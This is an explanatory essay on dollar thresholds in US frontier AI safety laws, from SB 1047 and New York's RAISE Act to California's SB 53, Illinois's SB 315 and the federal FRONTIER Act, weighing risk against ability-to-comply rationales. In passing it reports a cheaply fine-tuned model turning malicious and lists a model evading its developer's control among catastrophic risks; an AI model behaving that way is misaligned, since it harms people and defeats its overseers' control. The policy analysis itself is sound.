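# Dollar Thresholds in AI Law: Signs of Risk or Signs of Ability to Comply

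## What dollar thresholds are and the two reasons for having them

A dollar threshold in AI law is a sum of money above which a developer takes on legal duties, such as publishing a safety plan, reporting accidents or hiring an outside auditor. Developers below the threshold have fewer duties or none. Three American states now have such laws for the most powerful models: California, New York and, since July 2026, Illinois (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A bill before Congress would set higher thresholds.

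An early figure, which New York's legislature later used too, was $100 million. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), known as SB 1047, a developer would have owed duties on a newly trained model only if the training took more than 10^26 computer operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly, as the law firm Foley (2024) noted, over which models it covered. Take the cost figure alone. A supporter could defend it with either of two sentences:

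- A model that costs more than $100 million to train is likely to be powerful enough to do serious harm.
- A developer that can put $100 million into training one model can pay for compliance too, and is not a startup or a university lab.

The sentence about harm gives the risk rationale, which is that the dollar figure identifies models or developers likely to be dangerous. The sentence about money gives the capacity rationale, which is that the figure identifies developers able to bear the cost of complying. Either could be true while the other is false. The California legislators' findings give some support to each. One paragraph discusses biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and the next discusses keeping AI innovation and computing open to academic researchers and startups, though that second paragraph may have more to do with the public computing cluster the bill also proposed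 than with the $100 million threshold.

Both purposes also appear outside AI law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and applies more scrutiny to whoever is above it. Its two examples are both dollar figures, but the first reflects ability to comply and the second mainly reflects risk. The Fair Labor Standards Act exempts American businesses with less than $500,000 in yearly revenue from record-keeping duties, which spares small firms the paperwork. The Federal Reserve supervises banks with $250 billion or more in assets more closely because the failure of one could bring down others. In AI law, a single figure often has to serve both purposes.

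### The basic terms

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. Training an AI model means adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, through an enormous number of these operations, and the total is a rough measure of how much computation went into the model. The similar abbreviation FLOPS means operations per second, which is a speed, and the two are often confused. American drafters have mostly kept to the threshold of 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros, that President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set in 2023. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25.

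Training cost is the price of the computing used to train a model. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the RAISE Act as New York first passed it, counts only the final training run, priced at the average published US rates for rented cloud computing when the run starts. It excludes salaries, data, failed attempts and earlier experiments. A developer that owns its chips calculates the cost the same way as one that rents them.

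That sum is the number of operations multiplied by the price of each. Suppose, in round numbers, that a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. It performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a run of 10^26 operations needs about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million. If the rental price drops to $1 an hour, the same run costs about $69 million.

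The drop matters because SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act each had a cost floor, a minimum training cost that a model had to exceed in addition to the 10^26 operations. Neither would have covered a model from the $69 million run. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that SB 1047's floor excluded nothing at the time, since any run above 10^26 already cost more than $100 million. It would have begun to exclude models only as computing became cheaper. Whether that is a flaw depends on the rationale for the floor. On the risk rationale, there is no good reason to exempt the cheaper run, because it produces the same model with the same dangers. The exemption does serve the capacity rationale, since a developer who needed only $69 million may well be a smaller one.

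In the American laws, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The earlier texts added the cost floor to the definition (SB 1047 called the result a "covered model"). A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained such a model or begun to. A large frontier developer is one above a further dollar threshold, and it has heavier duties. Under California's current law, SB 53, every frontier developer must publish a basic report when it releases a new frontier model, but only a large one must write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the full text of the law.

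Distillation is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It can copy much of the stronger model's ability at a small part of the cost, which is a problem for any rule based on training cost. New York's legislators addressed this in the first RAISE Act, under which a model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if its own computing cost more than $5 million, a twentieth of the usual threshold. But the act's duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, so a new developer whose only model was a $6 million distilled one would have had no duties, even though the model counted as a frontier model.

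### Three different sums of money

A legislature can measure at least three things in dollars, and people who argue about "spending thresholds" often mean different ones.

Training cost applies to a single model. A developer can estimate it before training begins because it has to budget for the computing. The figure shows little about the rest of the business, because a rich company and a nearly bankrupt one would have the same training cost if they ran the same job on the same day.

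Total AI spending is measured per developer. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), or FRONTIER Act, uses this measure. It defines "AI-related development expenditures" as whatever a developer pays to develop, train, modify, secure or evaluate AI, however its accountants treat the money. On a plain reading, that includes the researchers' salaries and abandoned experiments that training cost omits. It also includes safety tests, so a developer that spends more on them reaches the threshold a little sooner. The thresholds are large because they cover 36 months of spending. The lower of the two tiers starts at $1 billion and the higher at $10 billion, and each also has a revenue test.

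Revenue is what a developer takes in from sales, whether or not the sales have anything to do with AI. California's SB 53 has a revenue test of $500 million in the previous calendar year, including the revenue of affiliated companies. In 2026, New York replaced its computing-based test for large developers with California's revenue test, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same figure. A revenue test can miss a pre-revenue lab, which has large investment and spending but little or no income from sales.

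The same lab can be above one dollar threshold and below another. A hypothetical lab spends $1.2 billion on AI over three years. Its one finished model took 2 × 10^26 operations, in a final run worth $150 million at cloud prices. It sells a little access to the model and earns $30 million a year. Its training cost is well over the old $100 million threshold. Its total spending is over the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold, and its $90 million of revenue over the three years exceeds the $50 million that the bill also requires. But its revenue is far below $500 million, so SB 53 would treat it as an ordinary frontier developer with the lighter set of duties.

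### Proxies and the two ways they miss

Legislators care about danger or ability to comply, but company accounts don't measure either. Legislators therefore use a proxy, a quantity they can measure in place of one they cannot. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that a model's abilities are hard to measure and generally cannot be measured until training is over, whereas a developer can estimate the amount of computing in advance. A rule that has to bind before or during training needs a measure that is available by then.

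The drawback is that training cost measures risk only indirectly. The same paper describes computing as a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk, and warns that rules built on nested proxies tend to drift from their purpose. A training-cost threshold adds another proxy by using dollars to stand in for computing. Each link can fail independently, since computing prices fall, better methods get more capability from the same computing, and a very capable model may still have few dangerous uses. The capacity rationale relies on fewer links, but they can fail too, because a developer that has spent $100 million may no longer have the money to comply.

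A proxy can err by covering developers the rule was not meant for (over-coverage) or by missing developers it was meant for (under-coverage). Which developers those are depends on the rationale for the rule. Suppose a ten-person company spends $4 million on distillation and produces a model that could give real help to someone building a biological weapon. None of the thresholds mentioned so far covers the company. This is a severe case of under-coverage on the risk rationale, but the correct result on the capacity rationale, because the law was meant to spare companies that small.

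### Where the two rationales agree and where they part

What each rationale implies for a developer depends on whether the developer's model is dangerous and whether the developer can bear the legal duties. Together, these two conditions give four possible cases.

| | Able to comply | Not able to comply |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous** | Risk rationale: cover. Capacity rationale: cover. | Risk rationale: cover. Capacity rationale: exempt. |
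| **Not dangerous** | Risk rationale: exempt. Capacity rationale: cover. | Risk rationale: exempt. Capacity rationale: exempt. |

Both rationales support regulating a rich developer with a dangerous model and exempting a poor developer with a harmless one. If every developer were one or the other, a drafter could pick a figure that separated them without saying which rationale it served. This probably explains much of the appeal of the $100 million threshold in 2024, when the few companies training models at that price were well funded and were the ones legislators worried about.

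Bommasani and colleagues warn about both of the other cases. They point out that small organisations, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, can build influential and possibly risky models, and that a test based on company size may cover huge firms from other industries that are only trying out AI. Their complaint was about conventional measures of company size, such as head count, and DeepSeek is better evidence that a developer can be small than that it could not have afforded to write a safety report. Still, the two kinds of developer they describe belong to the two cases in dispute.

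The case for covering a rich developer with a harmless model is also weaker than the other cases for coverage, because it rests on capacity alone. Risk gives lawmakers a reason to impose a duty. Capacity only helps them decide whom to excuse from a duty that has some other justification, since being able to afford an audit is no reason to have one. A threshold based on capacity alone would cover this developer only because it had no ground for exempting it. For this reason few drafters rely on a dollar figure by itself. The American texts pair it with a threshold of 10^26 operations, so a supermarket chain with $50 billion in sales and no frontier model has no duties under them.

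Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing a threshold according to its purpose. To encourage startups, they suggest an exemption based on revenue or head count. To prevent misuse of dangerous abilities, they would look at how the model performs in tests for those abilities. Dollar figures thus serve mostly to spare small firms in their advice. American drafters have separated the two purposes less clearly.

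### The laws and bills in order

Within two years, legislators tried all three measures. They started with training cost, then the states switched to revenue, and the federal bill used total spending.

- SB 1047, California (training cost): the legislature passed it in August 2024, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.
- RAISE Act as first passed, New York (training cost): the legislature passed it in June 2025 and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of state and foreign rules.
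- SB 53, California (revenue): Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.
- RAISE Act as amended, New York (revenue): Hochul signed the new version on 27 March 2026, the date in Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).
- SB 315, Illinois (revenue): Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.
- FRONTIER Act, Congress (total AI spending and revenue): Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still had it in committee that September.

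## Reading a law for the purpose its dollar figure serves

Legislators rarely write down why a bill contains a dollar figure. SB 1047 opens with four findings, and none of them mentions the $100 million figure. Readers have to infer whether a figure serves the risk rationale or the capacity rationale from the rest of the text and from what people said while the bill was being considered. Six questions will usually settle this, or at least show that the drafters had both purposes in mind. If a law has several dollar figures, the questions need to be answered separately for each one, because the figures may serve different purposes.

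### Six tests

1. What do the sponsors and the committee analyses say the figure is for? A committee analysis is a memo that legislative staff write for members before a hearing, and it often explains amendments. Only remarks about the figure itself are useful here. Sponsors of AI safety bills say that they want to prevent catastrophes, but that explains why a bill imposes duties, not why it spares some developers from them. The best evidence is what a sponsor said when adding the figure. Even that is a politician's account, and politicians tend to reassure whoever is complaining loudest.

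2. Does the figure measure a model or a developer? Dangerous abilities belong to a model, while the money to pay for compliance belongs to a developer. A cost per model therefore leans towards the risk rationale, and a developer's total spending or revenue leans towards capacity. For training cost the lean is slight, since only a developer with access to $100 million can spend it on one model.

3. Does the text join the figure to the FLOP threshold with "and" or with "or"? With "or", the dollar figure can bring in models that the FLOP threshold misses, which suits the risk rationale. With "and", it can only let models out. This is the most reliable of the six tests because it depends on logic and not on anybody's account of their motives.

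4. Whom does the text exempt by name? An exemption for universities, small businesses or charities usually points to capacity, because a model from a campus can be as dangerous as the same model from a company. It is worth finding out what reason the sponsor gave, though, since the obvious one is sometimes wrong.

5. How can the figure change? If it rises with consumer prices, the drafters were probably thinking of it as a sum of money in somebody's budget. If an agency can move it when evidence about dangerous models changes, they were thinking of it as a measure of risk. If only the legislature can move it, the figure may be a promise to the developers below it. A text with no updating clause tells a reader very little.

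6. Which duties does the figure switch on? Audits and written safety plans cost money, so there is a capacity reason to spare small developers from them. A ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model is different. A small developer may struggle to pay for the tests that would reveal the danger, but once it knows of the danger it can obey the ban for nothing, by not releasing the model. If the same figure switches on the ban too, capacity cannot be the whole explanation.

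### Why a cost floor joined by "and" can only subtract

If a law covers every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, adding a requirement that the model also cost more than $100 million to train would bring in no additional models, because those with too few operations would still be excluded. It would also exclude any covered models that cost $100 million or less. Whatever dollar amount the drafter picks, the covered group stays the same or shrinks.

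The models that drop out of the law's coverage and the models that stay all took more than 10^26 operations to train, and a model that drops out may have taken more than some that stay. With the round numbers from the earlier example, a rented chip performs 1.44 × 10^18 useful operations an hour. If one lab trains a model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations when chips rent for $2 an hour, the run costs about $153 million and the law covers the model. If the price later drops to $1 and a second lab trains a model with 1.4 × 10^26 operations, the run costs about $97 million and the law doesn't cover the model, although it took 27% more computing.

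As with the $69 million run, only the capacity rationale explains this result. The risk rationale explains why a drafter would set a FLOP threshold, but not why the drafter would exempt cheap models above it.

There are two ways to resist this conclusion. One is to point out that on any given day, with a single market price, the floor works as a higher FLOP threshold. At $1 an hour, $100 million buys 1.44 × 10^26 operations, so the floor exempts only the runs between 10^26 and that number, and those are the smallest of the covered runs. A drafter might prefer the higher threshold because larger models are more dangerous. But then the drafter could simply write 1.44 × 10^26. Using dollars makes the threshold depend on the rental price of chips, and a model does not become safer because chips got cheaper. (Whether a threshold ought to rise over time for other reasons is a separate question.)

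A FLOP count can overstate danger, because a developer with poor data or an outdated method can use 10^26 operations and get a mediocre model. Cost, as SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act defined it, is only the amount of computing multiplied by an average cloud price, so it does not correct the problem. A developer that wastes half of its operations doubles both its FLOP count and its cost.

Numerical precision is an exception. Chips work faster on numbers with fewer digits, so low-precision operations cost less, but both texts count every operation the same. If low-precision training produces weaker models, the FLOP count overstates their abilities and the lower cost corrects for that. But if the models are about as good, the lower cost exempts a model that should have been covered. A drafter worried about precision could specify it in the definition of an operation. A cost floor joined to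 the FLOP threshold by "and" also cannot correct the opposite error, where an efficient developer gets more dangerous abilities out of its computing than the FLOP count suggests. The risk rationale therefore explains at most a small part of what a joint cost floor does.

### SB 1047

SB 1047 originally defined the models it covered by training compute or expected performance, with no minimum cost. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a staff analysis for an April hearing, describes that earlier version. It covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or one that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well on common benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. A developer that matched the performance of a 10^26 model with less computing would have had the same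 duties as other covered developers.

Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, announced the change at a town hall. Transformer's *Wiener*, a news report of the event, quotes the explanation: "We're not looking to cover startups". By the Assembly hearing in June, the drafters had removed the benchmark alternative, which could only add models to the bill's coverage, and added the $100 million floor, which could only remove them. Both changes were mistakes under the risk rationale but make sense under the capacity rationale, because a smaller company might build a cheap model with frontier performance.

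Other supporters described the figure in the same way. Ari Kagan of Economic Security Project Action, speaking for one of the bill's sponsoring groups, told the audience that the definition was meant for a very small number of companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the staff analysis for the June hearing, calls the bill's requirements "not onerous" and gives the $100 million figure as the first reason. It adds that the bill would not create exorbitant costs for startups. Wiener also said that the bill was not after people making smaller models, which could be a remark about risk, but the FLOP threshold already excluded those models.

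The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* still objected that the definition penalised companies for the size of their investment. The signatories wrote that a company that crossed the threshold would be "regulated in perpetuity" while computing costs kept falling for its competitors. This is close to the two-labs example above, because the signatories, who wanted less regulation, were in effect pointing out that the floor would treat similar models differently.

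The figure applied to each model separately, so the second test slightly favors reading it as a sign of risk. Applying it per model also made it a rough measure of a developer's means. A company that trained ten models at $90 million each would have spent $900 million without having any duties, while a company that put everything it had into one $101 million run could have been subject to all of them.

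The drafters did not exempt universities or small businesses by name. The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) does limit "person" to individuals and nongovernmental bodies, so a state university might have argued that it was not covered, though a private university could not have. The lack of named exemptions does not count against the capacity rationale, because the dollar figure already served as an exemption. Staff could promise startups that the bill would not cover them, even though the definition did not mention startups.

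The rules for changing the figures are stronger evidence. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have updated the FLOP thresholds every year so that they applied to models posing a significant risk of critical harm. The bill used that term for mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain causes, and comparable disasters. The agency would have had to consider how much computing went into models already identified as likely to cause such harm. The dollar figure would have been adjusted each year for consumer inflation, to the nearest $100. At 3% inflation, the $100 million would have become $103 million after a year, regardless of changes in the price of computing or the abilities of models. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* states twice that the agency could not change the monetary thresholds.

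Different bodies therefore controlled the two numbers in the definition, and they applied different criteria. Inflation indexing alone is weak evidence of the dollar figure's purpose, since the drafters also indexed the $500 million damage figure and may have done so out of habit. The ban on agency changes is harder to explain as habit, because Assembly staff presented it as a safeguard for developers. Staff also acknowledged that the legislature might have to pass another law if the cost of a 10^26 model fell below $100 million and such models turned out to be broadly capable of critical harm. The agency was barred from changing the floor even though staff foresaw that it could exempt dangerous models.

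The bill's other cost figure applied to fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data. In the June version, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations created a new covered model and became responsible for it. The final version added that the fine-tuning must also cost more than $10 million. At the prices in the earlier example, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million, so this floor would have made no difference until chips rented for less than 48 cents an hour. It was useful as a simple assurance, repeated in the section-by-section summary, that anyone who fine-tunes a model with less than $10 million of computing has no obligations.

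The $10 million would have been useless as a sign of danger, because a small amount of fine-tuning can change how a model behaves. Assembly staff noted that GPT-4 was reportedly trained on 13 trillion tokens, or word fragments, whereas OpenAI reported changes in a model's behaviour after fine-tuning on roughly 200,000, which is one part in 65 million. Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, gave a more vivid example in its 2025 interview *The RAISE Act*. For about $25, researchers on a project he contributed to fine-tuned an OpenAI model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the model became malicious even on subjects unrelated to code.

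The original developer was presumably meant to remain responsible for cheap modifications, but the final wording puts even that in doubt. The drafters also added the $10 million threshold to the definition of a "covered model derivative", the modified copies that the original developer had to guard against. Read literally, the definition excluded a copy that someone fine-tuned for $25. The June text had no such condition, and a court might have declined to read the final text so literally, but the slip shows how easily a dollar figure meant to exempt one party can also exempt another.

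Under SB 1047, only developers above the thresholds had safety duties. They had to maintain cybersecurity, be able to shut the model down, publish a safety protocol, assess risks, undergo yearly outside audits and report incidents within 72 hours. They were also barred from using or releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Limited capacity explains why a small developer should not have to hire an auditor, but not why the ban should stop at $100 million. The legislators evidently did not believe that danger stopped there, since the whistleblower section protected a covered developer's employees who reported a critical danger from any AI model, even one that was not a covered model. The best reading of SB 1047 is that the FLOP figure was meant to track risk and the dollar figure ability to comply, and that the drafters let the dollar figure limit the ban because the ban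 and the other duties all depended on one definition.

### The RAISE Act as passed in 2025

The text that the New York State Senate passed in June 2025 kept SB 1047's joint threshold for models but dropped its fine-tuning clause. It also included the $5 million floor for distilled models and the $100 million threshold in total training costs that made a company a "large developer" with duties under the bill.

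Assembly Member Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the lower house, told Labenz that the $100 million figure was based on companies' capacity to comply. Critics had complained that earlier bills would cover startups and smaller companies, so he chose the figure to avoid that. He expected it to cover fewer than ten companies, or perhaps slightly more. The Senate sponsor's office made the same point in a press release, the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025), promising that the law would apply only to the largest companies and would not stifle innovation. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, still called the bill an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI startups. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the text clause by clause in *RTFB the RAISE Act*, replied that none of those startups would have to do anything.

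The $100 million floor for a single model works as it did in SB 1047. The distillation clause, however, begins with "or", so it adds models trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations, on the ground that they may have inherited a larger model's abilities. That reason is about risk, and Bores said the clause was largely a response to DeepSeek.

The developer's $100 million total then takes most of the addition away again. Anyone who had trained an ordinary frontier model had spent more than $100 million on that model alone, so the total could not exclude them. It could exclude only developers whose frontier models were all distilled. Running some hypothetical developers through the definitions gives these results:

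| Developer | Spending that counts | Duties? |
|---|---|---|
| Trains one model with 2 × 10^26 operations for $150 million | $150 million | Yes |
| Distils that model for $6 million and has no other frontier models | $6 million | No |
| Distils it 30 times, at $4 million each | None, because each model is below $5 million | No |
| Distils it 20 times, at $5.1 million each | $102 million | Yes |
| Distils it once, for $101 million | $101 million | Yes |
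| Buys all rights to the $150 million model and trains nothing | None | Yes |
| Is an accredited university that trains the $150 million model for academic research | $150 million | No |

So an independent distiller had no duties unless it was spending on the scale of a frontier lab. In the interview, Labenz asked whether a developer below both figures could distil as much as it liked. Bores agreed, and added that nobody who had spent less than $100 million on training would have duties. Bores also said that a future model like DeepSeek's would have to meet all the requirements, but that is true only if its developer had passed the $100 million total.

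The distillation also had to start from a model that met both the FLOP and the $100 million conditions. This left out models distilled from a distilled model, and models distilled from a 10^26 FLOP model that had cost only $90 million. As computing became cheaper, larger models would have fallen below the cost floor and lost coverage first, followed by the smaller models distilled from them.

The clause did cover models that the big labs distilled from their own. A lab that trained a $150 million model, kept it private and sold a smaller version distilled for $6 million would have needed a safety protocol for the smaller version too. Mowshowitz asked o3-pro, an OpenAI model, how many distilled models already met the $5 million condition. Its answer was that there were probably none, and that most future ones would likely come from the companies that trained the originals. A chatbot's estimate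 is weak evidence, but the prediction fits the incentives, since those companies have the best access to the models worth distilling.

The legislature had also narrowed this part of the clause. In the version that the New York State Senate received in March 2025, a distilled model counted as a frontier model however little it cost, and the $5 million figure appeared in the definition of a large developer instead. A lab already covered by the bill would have needed a safety protocol before deploying a distilled model that cost a few hundred dollars. Moving the figure removed that requirement. The March wording would not have covered a hedge fund with $100 million of specialised models and an intern who distilled a frontier model, because only spending on frontier models counted towards the total. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post thought it would. Nested definitions like these are easy to misread,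 so a drafter should test them on a few invented companies before settling on the figures.

New York's dollar figures measure both the model and the developer. Under the definition of a large developer, if a developer sold all its rights in a frontier model, the buyer became the large developer, regardless of what the buyer had spent or could afford. A five-person company that bought the model out of a bankruptcy would have had the full set of duties. After such a sale, the duties stayed with the model, as the risk rationale requires, whereas a distiller's duties depended on its spending.

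The total had no time limit either, as Bores told Labenz. A distiller spending $25 million a year on qualifying models would have crossed the threshold in its fifth year without growing. A lab that had spent $150 million in 2023 would have remained a large developer even if it was nearly out of money by 2026, although a measure of ability to comply should fall when a company's resources do.

The exemption for accredited colleges and universities applied only to their academic research. Limited capacity to comply does not explain the exemption well, because a university could need it only after spending more than $100 million on training frontier models, and by then it could surely afford a safety plan. Bores's reason was that the bill was about the temptation to skip safety steps under commercial pressure, and he did not see the same temptation in academic research. That reason concerns risk,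 but only part of it. A professor may have less reason than a company to rush a release, but someone who wanted to use the professor's model to build a weapon would find it just as useful. Startups do face commercial pressure, so the act spared them and universities on different grounds. SB 53 has no comparable exemption, according to *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, a chart by Gluck from the Future of Privacy Forum.

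The 2025 text contains no inflation adjustment and gives no agency the power to change the figures. Bores thought the legislature could always amend the law later, as it did in 2026. The lack of an updating provision is consistent with using the figures as signs of either risk or ability to comply.

The act applied either all of its duties to a developer or none of them. A large developer had to write and publish a safety protocol, keep its test records, put safeguards in place and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also could not deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which New York defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from certain causes. The distiller with one $6 million model was exempt from both the protocol requirement and the deployment ban. As with SB 1047, a developer's limited capacity to comply justifies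 only the exemption from the protocol requirement.

Between March and June the legislators also removed a yearly outside audit, probably the most expensive duty in the bill, and a requirement that new entrants publish a safety protocol before training began, but they kept the $100 million threshold. If they had based it on how much a developer must spend before it can afford to comply, cheaper duties should have lowered it. They also changed the maximum fines from a share of the developer's computing costs to fixed amounts of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Those happen to equal SB 1047's maximum fines, 10% and 30% of the computing cost, for a model that cost $100 million. For a $1 billion model, SB 1047 would have allowed a first fine of $100 million, while New York's limit stayed at $10 million. The fixed fines therefore weighed most on developers just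 above the threshold, who had the least money to pay them.

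## State laws that test models by compute and developers by revenue

SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act included a dollar figure in the definition of a model. SB 53, which Senator Wiener introduced the year after the SB 1047 veto, removed it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of cost. The act then uses revenue to classify developers. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

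The price of chips therefore no longer affects which models the law covers. SB 1047 would have covered the $153 million run in the earlier example but not the larger run that cost $97 million, whereas both produce frontier models under SB 53. The compute count includes fine-tuning and other later training, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by training in stages.

The revenue test has some odd effects. It counts sales, not profit, so a lab that sells $600 million of services and loses $2 billion is large. It also includes the sales of affiliates, which are companies under common control. A lab controlled by a $50 billion company therefore has to count its parent's sales, but a lab in which the same company holds a big minority stake, without control, counts only its own. The test also lags because it uses the previous year's revenue. A lab with revenue of $300 million in 2026 and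 $900 million in 2027 remains an ordinary frontier developer until 1 January 2028, so it could release a model in December 2027 under only the lighter duties.

### The updating clause

Readers of SB 1047 had to work out what its dollar figure was for. SB 53 comes close to stating it, in section 22757.14 of California's Business and Professions Code. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update three definitions, and each has its own target:

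- "Frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of AI development.
- "Frontier developer" should apply to developers of frontier models who are themselves at the frontier.
- "Large frontier developer" should apply to "well-resourced" frontier developers.

Only the definition of a large frontier developer contains a dollar figure, and only its target mentions resources, so the statute ties the figure to developers' capacity to comply. Under this clause, evidence that labs with $200 million in revenue had plenty of money for safety staff would be a reason to lower the $500 million figure, but a finding that they were building models as dangerous as anyone's would not be reason enough alone.

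The target for models fits the risk rationale less well, because whether a model is at the frontier depends on how it compares with other models. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to keep the FLOP threshold aimed at models that posed a significant risk of critical harm. SB 53's target moves with the leading labs. If they were training with 10^28 operations in a few years' time, a model trained with 2 × 10^26 might still be able to help someone build a biological weapon, but it would be far behind the frontier, and the Department would have grounds to recommend a threshold that excluded it. In the act's findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law.

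Following the frontier is reasonable for a law that mainly collects information, since people understand the newest models least. It would be a worse choice for a law meant to stop dangerous releases.

The Department must also consider whether developers can tell in advance that a definition will cover them, how simple it is to apply, and whether outsiders can check the result. Revenue does well on the first two. A developer knows early in January whether it will count as large that year. Outsiders can look up a listed company's sales but often must rely on press reports for a private one. The Department must also follow any definition in federal law as far as the act's purposes allow, so a federal spending test could eventually replace California's revenue test. The word "well-resourced" is broad enough to allow that. The present definition does not cover a pre-revenue lab with billions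 from investors, even though such a lab is well-resourced in any ordinary sense.

The Department can only recommend changes, and the legislature decides. *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a July hearing, describes an earlier version of the bill that would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation. The Attorney General could not have used that power to add developers who were less well-resourced or significantly behind the frontier. If such developers turned out to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General would have had to send the legislature a proposal promptly. That version openly addressed the conflict between the two rationales by using capacity to limit which developers the Attorney General could add and risk to determine when the Attorney General had to report. The September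 amendments removed both the power and the duty to report.

The California Department of Technology took public comments on the three definitions until June 2026. The first recommendations are due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's register of agency reports (*Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*), and none had appeared by early December 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, still lists which companies to cover among the decisions California has to make.

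A different set of proposals had already come out in November. The Governor of California's press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations from the Government Operations Agency, the Department's parent body. The agency wants the state to set baseline standards for all AI companies and to require independent testing throughout training, development and release. If "all" is meant literally, revenue would no longer determine who must meet the baseline. Small frontier developers would also find it harder to comply, because independent testing costs far more than the disclosures they owe now.

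### How the $500 million figure got into the bill

The version of SB 53 that reached the Assembly committee in July 2025 had no dollar threshold. Anyone who had trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations counted as a large developer, and the sponsors thought this one test identified both risk and ability to comply. A draft finding stated that the threshold "captures only highly resourced developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars". The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) still quoted this argument in September, from Wiener's office and the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors.

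The argument was already shaky then. *SB 53 FAQs*, a supporter's guide to the July version, puts the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run in the high tens of millions of dollars, citing an estimate by Heim and Koessler of $70 million in mid-2024. The Institute for Law & AI's paper put such runs above $100 million. A FLOP threshold can pick out rich developers only while computing is expensive, and computing gets cheaper every year.

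The committee's July amendments removed the finding and added a test of $100 million in yearly revenue. Staff said the change was meant to avoid "over-burdening smaller startups", and noted that the AI developer Anthropic had recently used the same figure in its proposal for transparency rules. They also presented the change as a response to Bommasani and colleagues, who had called training compute an imperfect basis for deciding whom to regulate and suggested using it as an easy-to-apply first filter. But adding a revenue test doesn't involve examining the model any more closely, and Bommasani and colleagues had advised in the same report against generic thresholds based on the developer, such as the one the committee added.

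A second staff analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), written for a hearing on 11 September, lists the increase in the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million among changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Other changes on the list cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed a yearly outside audit that would have started in 2030. As in New York, cheaper duties should have lowered a threshold based on ability to comply, but this one rose fivefold. Nobody in the two analyses argues that a company with $400 million in sales would struggle to write a safety plan. The revenue test serves the capacity rationale, but its level looks like the result of bargaining.

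The September amendments also created the lighter tier. Three hypothetical developers, each with one model above 10^26 operations, would have fared as follows:

| Revenue in the previous year | Before the July hearing | With the $100 million test | As enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | All the bill's duties | No duties | Lighter duties |
| $300 million | All the bill's duties | All the bill's duties | Lighter duties |
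| $800 million | All the bill's duties | All the bill's duties | All the bill's duties |

The lighter tier added duties for the smallest of the three, which would have had none under the July amendments. Staff nevertheless listed the tier as a way of narrowing the bill.

### Which duties depend on revenue

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control. The act divides the duties this way:

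| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers also |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | No duty | Write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and review it yearly |
| Report on releasing a model | Publish basic facts, such as a contact method, languages, intended uses and restrictions | Summarise the risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played |
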